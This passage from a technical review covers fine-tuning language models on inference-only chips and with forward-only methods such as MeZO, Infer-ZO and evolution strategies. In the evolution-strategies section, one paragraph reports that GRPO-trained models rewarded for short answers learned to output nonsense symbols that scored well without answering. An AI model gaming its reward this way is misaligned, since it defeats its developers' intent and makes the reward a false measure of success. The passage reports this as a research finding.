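A program can also receive weights as inputs, just as it receives text. Kumaresan did this for LoRA adapters. The frozen matrix W stays compiled into the program, and the adapter's matrices A and B arrive with each request, so switching adapters requires no recompiling. Orion has such programs for a single layer and for an attention block, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. The attention block has four frozen matrices, each with an adapter, so its program takes eight adapter matrices as inputs.

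Kumaresan built this for swapping adapters and did not train any. The adapter programs weren't yet connected to the pipeline that runs a complete model. Still, LoRA should suit the engine better than Orion's full training. The frozen weights would never need reloading, which would remove the 494-millisecond delay, and the CPU would compute only the small adapter gradients. Orion can run a backward pass on the engine and can take adapters as inputs, but nobody has yet reported a run that combines the two.

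The maderix project later passed all the weights as inputs. Its project page, *ANE Training*, lists 91 milliseconds per step for a 109-million-weight model of the same design as Orion's, and 412 milliseconds for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 596 million weights. These times aren't directly comparable with Orion's, because the steps may cover different amounts of text. The CPU still computed the weight gradients and ran the optimizer.

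*ANEForge* (Bryngelson, 2026) presents a Python package that computes both the gradients and the optimizer's update on Apple's Neural Engine. The engine has no backward operation, so the package writes the gradient of each operation as a combination of forward operations and does the same for the optimizer's update. For a matrix layer, the gradients for the input and the weights, dY W and dYᵀX, are ordinary matrix products, which the engine already computes whenever it runs a model. The weights and the optimizer's running averages can stay in buffers on the engine's side between steps, and the CPU supplies only the next batch of data and the learning rate.

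A small image classifier trained this way reached 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 72.9% for a PyTorch model of the same layout. ANEForge's *Training on the ANE* reports a four-layer language model that predicts text one character at a time. It correctly predicted about 65% of characters in text it hadn't seen, compared with about 20% for a baseline that uses only the frequency of each character. Although these models are tiny, their accuracy is better evidence of correct training than Orion's loss curve.

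| Project | Largest language model trained | Done on the engine | Done on the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaresan | 110 million weights | Forward pass, input gradients | Weight gradients, loss, optimizer |
| *ANE Training* | 596 million weights | Forward pass, input gradients | Weight gradients, loss, optimizer |
| Bryngelson | Small character-level models | All three phases of a step | Data and learning rate |

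### Which limits are in the silicon

The missing gradient operations, the compiled weights and the 119-compilation ceiling were all software limits. Programmers can remove a software limit by writing a different program for the same chip, but they can only sometimes work around a hardware limit, and doing so has drawbacks.

The engine's hardware multiplies only in FP16, so training on it needs the same loss scaling that is common on GPUs. A large scaling factor can cause a problem on the M1 and M2, where one step in calculating gradients for convolutions (the sliding filters in image models) turns any value above 4,094 into infinity. In one test in *Apple Neural Engine*, the gradients were exact with a factor of 384, and the first infinity appeared at 512. A real digit-recognition network still trained correctly with factors as high as 65,536 because its values in that step stayed small.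 The M5 handles the step differently and doesn't have the problem.

The maderix project reached only about 5 to 9% of the Neural Engine's peak speed, partly because every request to the engine adds a fixed delay, however little work it contains. Bryngelson measured this delay at about 74 microseconds on an M5 Pro, whether the program held one small operation or 128. Putting a whole training step into one program spreads the delay over more work, but compiling an eight-layer language model this way took about 162 seconds. Compiling one layer's programs and reusing them for every layer took about half a second, and ANEForge trained a 16-layer model with that method. None of these changes altered the chip, so the early speeds are a poor guide to how fast the engine could train with better software.

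### Qualcomm's inference card

Qualcomm sells the Cloud AI 100 Ultra as an inference card for servers. In October 2025 it announced that customers could also fine-tune models on it. *Unlocking affordable, scalable AI*, by Qualcomm employees Patil and Pujari, describes the service. A customer uploads a dataset, chooses a pretrained model and starts a job through a website, without installing anything. Cloud companies that run the cards, such as Cirrascale, offer the service.

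A new software layer lets PyTorch run on the card in eager mode, carrying out each operation as the program reaches it instead of compiling the whole model first. Inference compilers usually can't produce a backward pass, and eager mode is probably how the card gets around this limit. PyTorch already breaks a backward pass into single operations, so the card needs only a working version of each one. The card's processor is a Hexagon NPU, from the same family as the one in Zheng's phones.

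Qualcomm's example is a LoRA adapter trained on the card to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's model of 8 billion weights, write in simpler language. Qualcomm reports that fine-tuning lowered the US school grade needed to understand the model's writing, as estimated by readability formulas, from 12.08 to 8.05. Its post calls the result suitable for elementary school pupils, but grade 8 is well above elementary school.

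A change this large is reasonable evidence that an adapter trained on the card and changed the model's style. It doesn't show that training was as accurate as on a GPU, because the post compares the model only with its own earlier version and reports no check of whether the simpler answers were still correct. The post also describes the service as affordable and power-efficient but gives no training time, energy figure, price or GPU comparison, and it doesn't state how much of each training step ran on the server's CPU. Zheng and colleagues published all of these for their phones except a price. An independent test of the card would need the same measurements, starting with the training loss of a matched GPU run.

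### Access from outside and from the vendor

The code for Orion, maderix and ANEForge is public, so anyone with a Mac can repeat the Apple experiments and look for mistakes in the code. But all three depend on private interfaces that Apple can change in any update. Bryngelson found that only one function the package relies on had changed across the macOS releases tested. Errors in Apple's compiler were a bigger problem. In six cases it accepted a program and translated it wrongly. These errors caused no trouble for Apple's own apps as long as those apps never used the same combinations. The App Store doesn't allow apps that use private frameworks, so these projects can't reach ordinary iPhone users through it.

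A vendor can offer and maintain the same capability for every customer at once, and for much larger models, but it can also withdraw it. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* is a toolkit for making LoRA adapters for the language model built into Apple's operating systems. Training takes place on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or on a Linux machine with GPUs, and the phone only runs the finished adapter. Developers need Apple's permission to include an adapter in an app. The current version of the toolkit is the last, and it doesn't work with iOS 27, macOS 27 or later systems.

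An "inference-only" label describes the software a vendor supports when it sells the chip. The vendor can't promise that the chip will never train, because later software may add that ability without any change to the silicon. Qualcomm wrote such software for its own chip, and outsiders wrote it for Apple's. Any export rule that relies on the label therefore can't guarantee that a chip won't be used for training.

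Apple could try to enforce the inference label by restricting who may submit programs, since its system software compiles and signs every program before it reaches the engine. Blocking training while allowing inference would be harder. ANEForge's backward pass uses operations that ordinary models also use, so a filter that blocked them would block those models too. The filter would have to recognize a whole training step, and a developer could split that step into separate programs, as Orion does. For a buyer, the chip's hardware is a more reliable guide than its label: how much memory it can reach, which number formats it multiplies, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and whether its weights can change at all.

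### Slow demonstrations on small models

The Apple experiments may prove little. Orion's model barely learned, and it was about 36 times smaller than the 4-billion-weight model trained on Zheng's phones. On an M5 Pro, the engine trained a digit recognizer of about 200,000 weights in 0.93 seconds, compared with 0.87 on the Mac's GPU and 1.40 on its CPU. ANEForge predicts that the GPU's lead will grow on larger models. The maderix page warns that press coverage overstated the project, which can't replace GPU training beyond small research models.

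This is a good argument against claims that the engine is a practical training chip, but one correct run, however small the model, is enough to disprove the claim that it cannot train. The maderix page attributes the barrier to "software support, not hardware capability", which is right about the backward pass, although the FP16 format is a hardware limit.

Model size matters more for how far the results extend. A larger model needs more memory and more requests to the engine, and its gradients may exceed the FP16 range where a small model's don't. The phone results suggest that software can handle these problems, but the Hexagon's design differs from that of Apple's engine, so the most relevant test for Apple's engine would be a LoRA run on a model of several billion weights.

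Apple users have little practical reason to wait for software support for training on the Neural Engine, because they can already train on the GPU. Geyko used an iPhone's GPU to train adapters for a model with 3 billion weights, about five times as many as the largest model trained on the engine. The engine's main potential advantage is lower energy use. In Bryngelson's measurements, it used about one-ninth as much energy as the GPU to run ResNet-18, an image classifier. Those measurements cover only inference, and the savings would be smaller for a training step in which the CPU computes the weight gradients.

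## MeZO: fine-tuning with forward passes alone

The systems described so far all had to supply a backward pass that a chip's inference software lacked. Forward-only training does not need one. The trainer changes the weights slightly, runs the model, measures how the loss responds, and uses the result to estimate which way to move the weights. If the estimate is good enough, a chip that can run a model and accept small changes to its weights can fine-tune it without new kernels.

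Malladi, Gao and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) that this can work on large language models. Their method, MeZO, is a memory-efficient version of zeroth-order optimization, an older family of techniques that use only a function's values, not its gradient.

### The estimator

Write θ for the list of weights that training may change and L for the loss on a small batch of examples. MeZO draws a random direction z, which has one random number for each weight, and chooses a small distance ε, such as 0.001. It then moves all the weights a little way along z, measures the loss, moves them the same distance the other way, and measures again. The estimated gradient is

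g = z × [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

The fraction is the slope of the loss along z. The new weights are θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. The weights move backwards along z if the loss rises in that direction, and forwards if it falls.

Storing z would double the memory for the weights, because z has as many numbers as they do. MeZO stores only the seed of the random number generator and regenerates z from it. Each step adds εz to the weights in place, runs the model, subtracts 2εz, runs the model again, then restores the weights and applies the update. The trainer keeps two loss values and the seed. It stores no activations, weight gradients or running averages, so memory stays at the level of inference. Malladi and colleagues could train a model of 30 billion weights on one GPU with 80 GB. Dang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FZOO*, put the memory requirement for OPT-30B, a model of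 that size, at 633 GB with the Adam optimizer and backpropagation.

When MeZO perturbs the whole model, the chip must rewrite every weight three times per step. This is slow on Apple's Neural Engine, where Kumaresan needed 494 milliseconds to reload the weights once, and impossible on a chip whose weights are part of the circuit. Perturbing only a LoRA adapter avoids the problem.

Limited precision is a harder problem to avoid. If the gradient has length 1 and ε is 0.001, the two losses typically differ by about 0.002. FP16 can represent numbers between 2 and 4 only in steps of about 0.002, so rounding losses in that range to FP16 would lose most of the signal. The trainer can compute the final loss on the CPU in 32 bits, but this doesn't undo rounding inside the model's layers.

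### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its loss is

L = (a − 1)² + (b + 2)²

Both weights start at 0, where the loss is 5. The true gradient there is (−2, 4), so training should raise a and lower b.

Let the random direction be (1, −1) and ε be 0.1. The loss is 4.42 at (0.1, −0.1) and 5.62 at (−0.1, 0.1). The slope is (4.42 − 5.62)/0.2 = −6, and multiplying it by the direction gives the estimate (−6, 6). Both signs are right, but both magnitudes are too large.

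With the direction (1, 1), the losses are 5.22 and 4.82, the slope is 2, and the estimate is (2, 2). The sign for a is now wrong, but the step still reduces the loss because the loss changes faster with b than with a. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (−0.2, −0.2), where the loss is 4.68. A step using the true gradient at the same learning rate would have reduced it to 3.2.

The average of (−6, 6) and (2, 2) is (−2, 4), the exact gradient. This works because the two directions are perpendicular and together cover every way two weights can move. The calculation takes four forward passes. For a model with 4 billion weights, one exact gradient would take 4 billion perpendicular directions and 8 billion forward passes. MeZO instead uses one direction per step and relies on the errors cancelling over many steps.

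### Why more weights need more steps

The estimates scatter widely around the true gradient, and statisticians measure the scatter as variance. In the example, the squared lengths of the two estimates are 72 and 8, an average of 40, while the squared length of the true gradient is 20. Dang and colleagues give the general formula for directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. Averaged over N random directions in a model with d weights, the estimate has an expected squared length of

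(N + d − 1)/N × the squared length of the true gradient

The factor is 2 when d = 2 and N = 1, as in the example. With 4 billion weights and N = 1, it is 4 billion, and nearly all of that length is random movement. The learning rate has to be smaller to keep this movement from damaging the model, so training takes more steps. Averaging eight directions lowers the factor only to 500 million.

Parfenov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling*, describe the same problem in terms of angles. The squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient averages 1/d, so in a large model a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Their bound on the number of steps the standard method needs is proportional to d.

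Malladi and colleagues used MeZO to train models with billions of weights in thousands of steps, even though that bound would make this impractical. The bound describes the worst case. When a pretrained model is fine-tuned, the loss seems to change strongly along relatively few directions, a property called low effective rank, and random movement along the many flat directions does little harm. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *GRZO* that training speed can then be independent of the number of weights. If so, the difficulty of a forward-only run depends mostly on how many directions the task needs, which can differ greatly between tasks.

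### The results of 2023

The main test of MeZO used OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight model from Meta. MeZO trained for 20,000 steps and backpropagation for 625. On 7 of 11 tasks, the best version of MeZO scored within about one percentage point of backpropagation or above it. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the right answer to a question. Malladi and colleagues reported that MeZO used up to 12 times less memory than backpropagation. Because MeZO needs only a number from each forward pass, it can also train directly on a measure such as accuracy, which has no usable gradient.

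MeZO saves memory but requires a lot more computation in total. Dang and colleagues count a backward pass as about three forward passes, so an Adam step counts as four forward passes and a MeZO step as two. At equal batch sizes, 20,000 MeZO steps therefore take 16 times as much computation as 625 Adam steps.

MeZO would be slow on a phone. Tan and colleagues train for 20,000 steps, with 16 examples in each. If the examples were as long as the LaMP-2 film records, which average 343 tokens, the two forward passes per step would cover about 220 million tokens in total. Qwen3.5-4B needs about 7.1 billion FLOP per token for its matrix products with frozen weights, so the matrix engine in the OnePlus 13T would take almost four days even at its peak speed. Zheng's complete LaMP-2 runs with backpropagation took 3 to 9 hours on phones.

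### Reducing the noise

Researchers have since tried to get more information out of each forward pass. LoZO, published in 2025, replaces the dense random matrix for each layer with the product of two thin random matrices, on the grounds that gradients in fine-tuning also have low rank. The directions are still random and do not depend on the data.

*Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces MeZO-SVRG, which corrects each noisy gradient estimate with a reference periodically computed over the whole dataset. They reported that it reached up to 20% higher test accuracy than MeZO and often passed MeZO's best score in half the GPU time. Tan and colleagues point out that it doubles the memory that training holds permanently, which removes part of the reason for using MeZO. Parfenov and colleagues' method learns which directions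 have been useful, but it has to store an average direction as large as the set of weights it trains. This takes a lot of memory for a full model but little for an adapter.

FZOO, the method of Dang and colleagues, measures the unperturbed loss once and compares it with the loss in N random directions, so N directions take N + 1 forward passes instead of 2N. It then divides the step by the standard deviation of the N losses. This makes steps larger where the loss is flat and smaller where it is steep, somewhat as Adam does, but without Adam's stored averages. On RoBERTa-large (350 million weights), with 16 training examples per class, FZOO averaged 71.4% over six tasks, compared with 67.4% for MeZO and 74.9% for backpropagation. Dang and colleagues claim that FZOO needs 18 times fewer forward passes than MeZO on that model and three times fewer on average across models.

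GRZO perturbs the model in a different direction for each example in the batch, whereas MeZO uses one direction and averages the loss over all the examples. In the two-weight example, GRZO could test (1, −1) on one training record and (1, 1) on another in the same pair of forward passes. Storing a separate random matrix for each example would take too much memory, so GRZO uses one shared matrix and flips the signs of its rows and columns differently for each example.

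With a batch of B examples, this can cut the variance by as much as a factor of B. The gain depends on how well the examples agree about where the weights should go. Tan and colleagues derive an effective number of directions

B_eff = cB + (1 − c)

where c is the average cosine between the gradients of different examples. If all the examples pull the same way, c is 1 and 16 examples are worth 16 directions. If c is 0.2, they are worth only 4. Measured over nine tasks on Llama3-8B, GRZO averaged 78.6%, FZOO 76.5% and MeZO 75.6%. On OPT-13B the averages were 70.5%, 70.0% and 67.9%. In a run on one of the tasks, GRZO used 0.5% more memory than inference alone and took 23% longer per step than MeZO.

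GRZO's comparison with backpropagation on RoBERTa-large probably contains a copying error. The results are for 512 training examples per class, but the scores for full fine-tuning with backpropagation are identical to the ones Dang and colleagues report for 16 examples per class. All three forward-only methods beat those scores, by wide margins on some tasks, but the comparison can't support a claim that forward-only training is better.

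### AGZO and the NPU scores

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AGZO*, choose directions using information the forward pass already produces. The weight gradient of a layer is dW = dYᵀX, so each row is a weighted sum of the rows of X, the layer's input activations. Any part of a perturbation outside the space spanned by those activations can't match the gradient. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, and found that in most layers, the ten strongest directions in the activations captured almost all of the gradient.

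AGZO uses only the strongest activation direction in each layer. It finds that direction during the normal forward pass with a few small matrix products, then discards the activations. It perturbs the layer's weights by a random column multiplied by that direction. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the expected cosine between a MeZO estimate and the true gradient is about 0.0002. The formula for AGZO gives about 0.012 times the fraction of the gradient's length that lies along the chosen direction.

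This comparison considers each layer on its own, but a forward-only step perturbs all the layers at once. Tan and colleagues observe that a single loss difference mixes the effects of every layer, so each layer's estimate also contains noise from all the others. Lin and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-0.6B fit this, since AGZO's directions were consistently closer to the true gradient than MeZO's, but the cosine similarities were small for both.

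Averaged over eight tasks, Qwen3-0.6B scored 73.5% with MeZO, 73.6% with LoZO, 76.9% with AGZO and 81.6% with backpropagation. On Qwen3-4B, AGZO beat MeZO by only about one point. Backpropagation ran out of memory on the same GPUs, so there is no first-order score for that model. On the six Qwen3-4B tasks with a fixed choice of answers, putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with no training, averaged 80.6%, compared with 81.8% for MeZO and 82.8% for AGZO.

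Lin and colleagues also report scores on Huawei's Ascend 910B2, a server NPU, for a Pangu model with 1 billion weights designed for small devices. The averages over six tasks are 0.709 for AGZO, 0.703 for MeZO, 0.667 for LoZO and 0.738 for first-order training. The training ran on GPUs and the NPU only ran the finished models, although the section's heading refers to cross-platform fine-tuning. The results therefore show that a model fine-tuned on one kind of chip keeps most of its accuracy on another, but not whether an NPU can do the training.

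The figure of 0.738 also looks wrong, because the six first-order scores in the same table average 0.751. Using that average widens AGZO's gap from 2.9 points to 4.2. AGZO scored slightly lower on the NPU than on the GPU. Lin and colleagues suggest that numerical differences affecting small perturbations may be the cause, but this doesn't fit, because the perturbations happen during training and no training ran on the NPU.

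### Forward-only training through phone engines

MobiZO, which Gao, Ziashahabi and colleagues published in 2025, runs this kind of training through a phone's inference software. It uses the mobile runtime ExecuTorch and perturbs a LoRA adapter instead of the full model, running several perturbed copies of the adapter in one batch. The engine only has to accept the adapter's matrices as inputs and return the model's outputs. The CPU can do the rest, which is drawing random numbers, comparing losses and updating a few megabytes of adapter weights. Zheng and colleagues also cite MobiEdit, a 2026 system that uses forward-only updates on a phone to edit the knowledge stored in the phone's model.

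This division of work suits chips that are hard to program. Kumaresan's programs for Apple's Neural Engine, for example, already take LoRA adapters as inputs. A forward-only trainer could use these programs, and would avoid the recompiling that slowed the early Apple experiments. However, what the model can learn this way depends on the estimator, and forward-only training did worse than backpropagation in the most direct comparison on a phone-sized personal task.

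### The comparison on LaMP-2

Zheng and colleagues trained three models on LaMP-2, the film-tagging benchmark, with both MeZO and backpropagation. They used the same data and put adapters on the same matrices for both methods, and tried several learning rates for MeZO. The best MeZO scores were 37.9%, 37.0% and 34.8%, more than 20 points below those of the adapters trained on the phones. For Llama-3.2-3B, none of the MeZO adapters scored significantly differently from the model before training.

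MeZO ran on an RTX 5090, a desktop GPU, so the phone's heat, memory and number formats can't explain its failure. The comparison also slightly favours MeZO, since Zheng and colleagues report its best result across all the runs they tried, as measured on the 692 test records.

The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The last column is the share of backpropagation's improvement over the untrained model that MeZO achieved. All scores are percentages, and scores that cover more than one task are averages.

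| Test | Before training | MeZO | Backpropagation | MeZO's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 6 tasks (Dang and colleagues) | 49.5 | 67.4 | 74.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 8 tasks (Lin and colleagues) | 52.5 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 72% |
| Pangu-1B, 6 tasks (Lin and colleagues) | 59.3 | 70.3 | 75.1 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, LaMP-2 | 31.8 | 37.9 | 59.0 | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B, LaMP-2 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 1% |
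| Llama-3.2-3B, LaMP-2 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 61.1 | 9% |

On the short standard tasks, MeZO achieved about 70% of the gain for three different models. On LaMP-2 it achieved between almost none and a fifth of it. The number of trained weights can't explain the difference, because Zheng and colleagues trained only adapters on LaMP-2, whereas the other tests trained every weight. By the simple variance argument, LaMP-2 should have been easier.

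### Why both results can be true

Zheng and colleagues don't explain why MeZO failed, but the reason may lie in how researchers set up the short tasks. In the original MeZO experiments, a prompt turned each classification task into a sentence for the model to complete, and the training loss compared only the two or three words that could be answers, such as "great" and "terrible" for a film review. A pretrained model has already learned what these words mean and can usually tell a good review from a bad one. Training mostly has to shift the balance between a few words, which may require changing the weights along only a few directions. When Malladi and colleagues removed the prompt, MeZO's accuracy collapsed, as one would expect if the method had relied heavily on it.

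In LaMP-2 the model reads a film's description and two earlier examples from the same user, then has to predict the tag the user gave the film. The answer depends partly on people's tagging habits, which the model can't know beforehand. The tag comes from a longer list, and the model has to generate it as ordinary text, choosing from its whole vocabulary (248,320 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B). Learning this probably needs many separate adjustments, and different records may pull the weights in different directions. Both make a random direction less useful, so LaMP-2 may have a low c in GRZO's formula.

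The scores over time also fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-2B reached 37.86% after 5,000 MeZO steps and 37.72% after 10,000, so longer training at that learning rate didn't help. In the convergence bound of Tan and colleagues, one term shrinks with more steps, but another depends on the learning rate and the noise and does not. A smaller learning rate would reduce the second term but require many more steps, and the forward passes are already the most compute-intensive part.

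MeZO can still do well on tasks that require generating text. On SQuAD, where the model must write out an answer from a passage, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.583 to 0.870. However, the answer is already in the passage, so training may mainly teach the model the expected format. Gautam and colleagues report that MeZO-SVRG, a lower-noise variant, works without task-specific prompts, which suggests that reducing noise can replace some of the help a prompt provides.

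Nobody appears to have tried the newer methods on LaMP-2. On the short tasks, FZOO, GRZO and AGZO improved on MeZO by less than one point to about four, while the gap on LaMP-2 is 21 to 26 points. The newer methods may gain more on harder tasks than on those where MeZO already does well. Running GRZO or AGZO on LaMP-2 would test this, and running MeZO with the loss restricted to the permitted tags would show how much of the failure comes from vocabulary size. Both experiments would fit on the desktop GPU that Zheng and colleagues already used.

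## Fine-tuning as requests to an inference server: Infer-ZO and evolution strategies

MobiZO showed that a phone's inference engine can do the forward passes of a training step if it accepts adapters as inputs. Servers already have engines that do this. A company that hosts a language model for many customers usually keeps one copy of the base model and a separate LoRA adapter for each customer. Typical systems hold thousands of adapters and process requests for different ones in the same batch, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) uses this ability to turn forward-only training into ordinary requests. Its system, Infer-ZO, runs on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine.

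Wasted work in existing trainers motivated Infer-ZO. MeZO-style code usually writes every weight four times per step, because it restores the original values and applies the update separately. Of 22 later methods with public code, 18 descend from MeZO's training code, so most repeat this pattern. Even LoZO, whose random directions are products of thin matrices, multiplies the matrices out in its released code and writes the full result into the weights. On Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights, this moves 1,093 GB of weight data per step.

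### One training step

Li and Ding divide a forward-only step into four parts, which they call direction, query, estimator and update.

For each weight matrix W, the trainer draws two thin random matrices, U and V, and uses UVᵀ/√r as the random direction. With rank r = 2, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 16,384 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. UVᵀ has the same form as a LoRA adapter, with U in place of B and Vᵀ in place of A.

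**Query.** The trainer sends the engine the same training examples twice, with a different adapter each time. The two versions of the layer use the weights

W ± (ε/√r)UVᵀ

The engine multiplies by W as usual and adds the adapter's small contribution, so it never writes a changed copy of W. For each request, it returns the loss on the training text, which takes one forward pass and no text generation.

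**Estimator.** The trainer computes the slope c = (L₊ − L₋)/2ε from the two losses, exactly as MeZO does.

The weight update is −ηc UVᵀ/√r, where η is the learning rate. It is also a product of thin matrices, so the trainer can keep it in an adapter.

### Keeping the base model frozen

Adding a new pair of thin matrices at every step would soon make the adapter as large as the base model. Infer-ZO avoids this by keeping V fixed for a number of steps and drawing only a new U each time. The updates then share their right-hand factor, and the trainer can add up the left-hand ones. If P is the sum of the U matrices, each multiplied by its own step size, the total change so far is PVᵀ, which still has rank 2. The next pair of requests carries

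(P ± (ε/√r)U)Vᵀ

so the model under test includes everything learned so far. The drawback is that, until V changes, training can only adjust how a layer responds to two fixed combinations of its inputs.

The trainer therefore draws a new V at regular intervals and stores the finished pair, P and V, in one of the engine's adapter slots. Over 20,000 steps with a new V every 500, it accumulates 40 pairs of rank 2, for a total rank of 80. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, these pairs contain 655,360 numbers, equal to 3.9% of the number of frozen weights. Since the total is known before training starts, the engine can reserve the space and leave the base model unchanged.

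This figure is a calculation of capacity. Li and Ding's learning runs mostly drew a new V every 50 steps, which would need a total rank of 800 over 20,000 steps. Large adapters slow the engine down. On OPT-2.7B, a step took 37 milliseconds with a total rank of 64 and 54 milliseconds with a total rank of 512. Alternatively, the adapter can stop growing at a fixed size, and training can go back through the stored V matrices and keep adding to their P matrices. In 20 runs with this method, the base weights did not change. The final loss was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than with direct updates to the weights.

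### What the speed figures measure

On Qwen3-14B, a complete training step took 92.99 milliseconds, 1.16% longer than the 91.93 milliseconds the same requests took without the perturbations and the update. A less direct estimate put this overhead at 3.3% for Qwen3-14B and at 1.6 to 10.2% across 15 models, with the highest percentages on small models.

Infer-ZO shortens each step, but it still has to run the forward passes and doesn't reduce the number of steps. At 93 milliseconds each, 20,000 steps would take about 31 minutes on the professional GPU that Li and Ding used. Their test used short film reviews, and longer examples take proportionally more time.

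Compared with the released LoZO code, steps were 2.1 to 9.9 times faster on the film reviews, and the gain grew with the size of the model. Li and Ding broke it down for Qwen3-14B:

| Change to the trainer | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|
| Released LoZO code | 911 |
| Trial changes stay in thin matrices | 516 |
| Updates stay in thin matrices too | 304 |
| Trial changes go to the serving engine as requests | 205 |
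| Engine skips the padding in short examples | 98 |

The last row has little to do with adapters. Training software often pads short examples, as Tether's did, and a batch of uneven examples can contain more padding than text. Any trainer could leave the padding out. On BoolQ, a question-answering task, Infer-ZO trained Qwen3-14B only 3.5 times faster than LoZO did, compared with 9.3 times on the film reviews.

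Infer-ZO learns about as well as LoZO, the slower original. After 20,000 steps on film reviews, OPT-1.3B (1.3 billion weights) averaged 91.4% accuracy with Infer-ZO and 91.1% with LoZO. Infer-ZO therefore probably shares the weaknesses of forward-only training. Its learning tests were mostly short classification tasks, which MeZO learns well, and none resembled LaMP-2, on which MeZO learned very little.

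### Users and training on one engine

Because the base model never changes, the engine can answer users while it trains. Users' requests go to the base model, training requests use their own adapters, and both can share a batch. In 31 mixed batches on Qwen3-8B, the users' answers and the training losses were exactly the same as when the engine processed them separately. This test used a vLLM setting that keeps results independent of what else is in the batch.

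Li and Ding measured the effect on speed at three levels of user traffic, giving users' requests priority. User throughput stayed at 98.6 to 99.1% of its baseline, which was measured on an engine already carrying a heavy background load of ordinary adapter requests. At the middle traffic level, the engine completed 10.18 user requests per second with that load, and 10.05 to 10.08 when the same load also included training updates. Training therefore slowed user requests hardly more than other background requests of the same size. The test didn't measure how much throughput users lose when an operator adds such background work to an engine that was only serving them.

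Other systems, including FlexLLM, LLMStation and DeltaServe, also share accelerators between serving and fine-tuning. Li and Ding suggest going further by using live traffic as the training data. The engine would answer a small share of users with slightly altered adapters, and users' feedback would replace the loss. They haven't built this, but a single request would then both use and train the model, making it even harder to decide which of the two legal categories applies.

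### Evolution strategies

MeZO and Infer-ZO compare the model's output with a known correct text. For many tasks no such text exists, but a program can check the result, such as the answer to a maths problem. Developers usually train models on these tasks with reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the better answers more likely.

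Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, do this with forward passes alone. The trainer makes N randomly altered copies of the model, lets each one answer the same questions, and gives each a score. It then moves the weights towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly:

θ_new = θ + α × (z₁ε₁ + … + z_Nε_N)/N

εᵢ is the random change in copy i, α sets the size of the step, and zᵢ is copy i's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. If three copies solve 10%, 20% and 30% of the questions, their z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update moves along the third copy's change and against the first copy's, while the second copy's change contributes nothing.

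*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used a population of 30 to train all the weights of seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights, which suggested that evolution strategies could never work for language models. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies improved on the base models by 36.4% on average, compared with 21.4% for the best GRPO setting and 17.9% for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. On the smallest model, evolution strategies reached 14.4% accuracy, while GRPO and PPO stayed at 0.3%.

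A second experiment rewarded a Qwen model only for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce a few nonsense symbols, which earned a high reward without answering anything, unless training also penalized them for moving too far from the base model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour weights whose neighbours also score well, and that weights that exploit the reward in this way rarely have such neighbours.

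One possible reason that 30 copies are enough is that only a few directions matter in a pretrained model, which also helps MeZO. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites evidence that the loss curves strongly in only a few dimensions during fine-tuning.

The method still needs a lot of computation. When Li and Ding repeated the Countdown experiment, 30 copies of the model each answered 200 questions per iteration, so 500 iterations produced 3 million answers of up to 1,024 tokens each.

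### Replications and forgetting

Later studies don't support the large advantage over reinforcement learning. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared Qiu's code with a different implementation of GRPO on Countdown and three sets of maths problems. They used 200 training examples per task and a population of 30, and reported each run's highest accuracy, in percent.

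| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B, evolution strategies | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategies | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues describe the gaps as 3 to 4 points, but on Countdown with the Llama model the gap was 22. Li and Ding's Countdown runs on the same Qwen model ended between 28% and 35%, compared with 53% for Abdi and colleagues, even though both groups used 200 training examples and a population of 30. Differences in evaluation or software can evidently matter more than the choice of training method, so a single Countdown result is weak evidence for either method.

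Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged abilities the model already had. As the Qwen model trained on Countdown, its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after its Countdown score had stopped improving. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 iterations, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times further from their original values than GRPO had, and Abdi and colleagues propose this as the cause of the decline.

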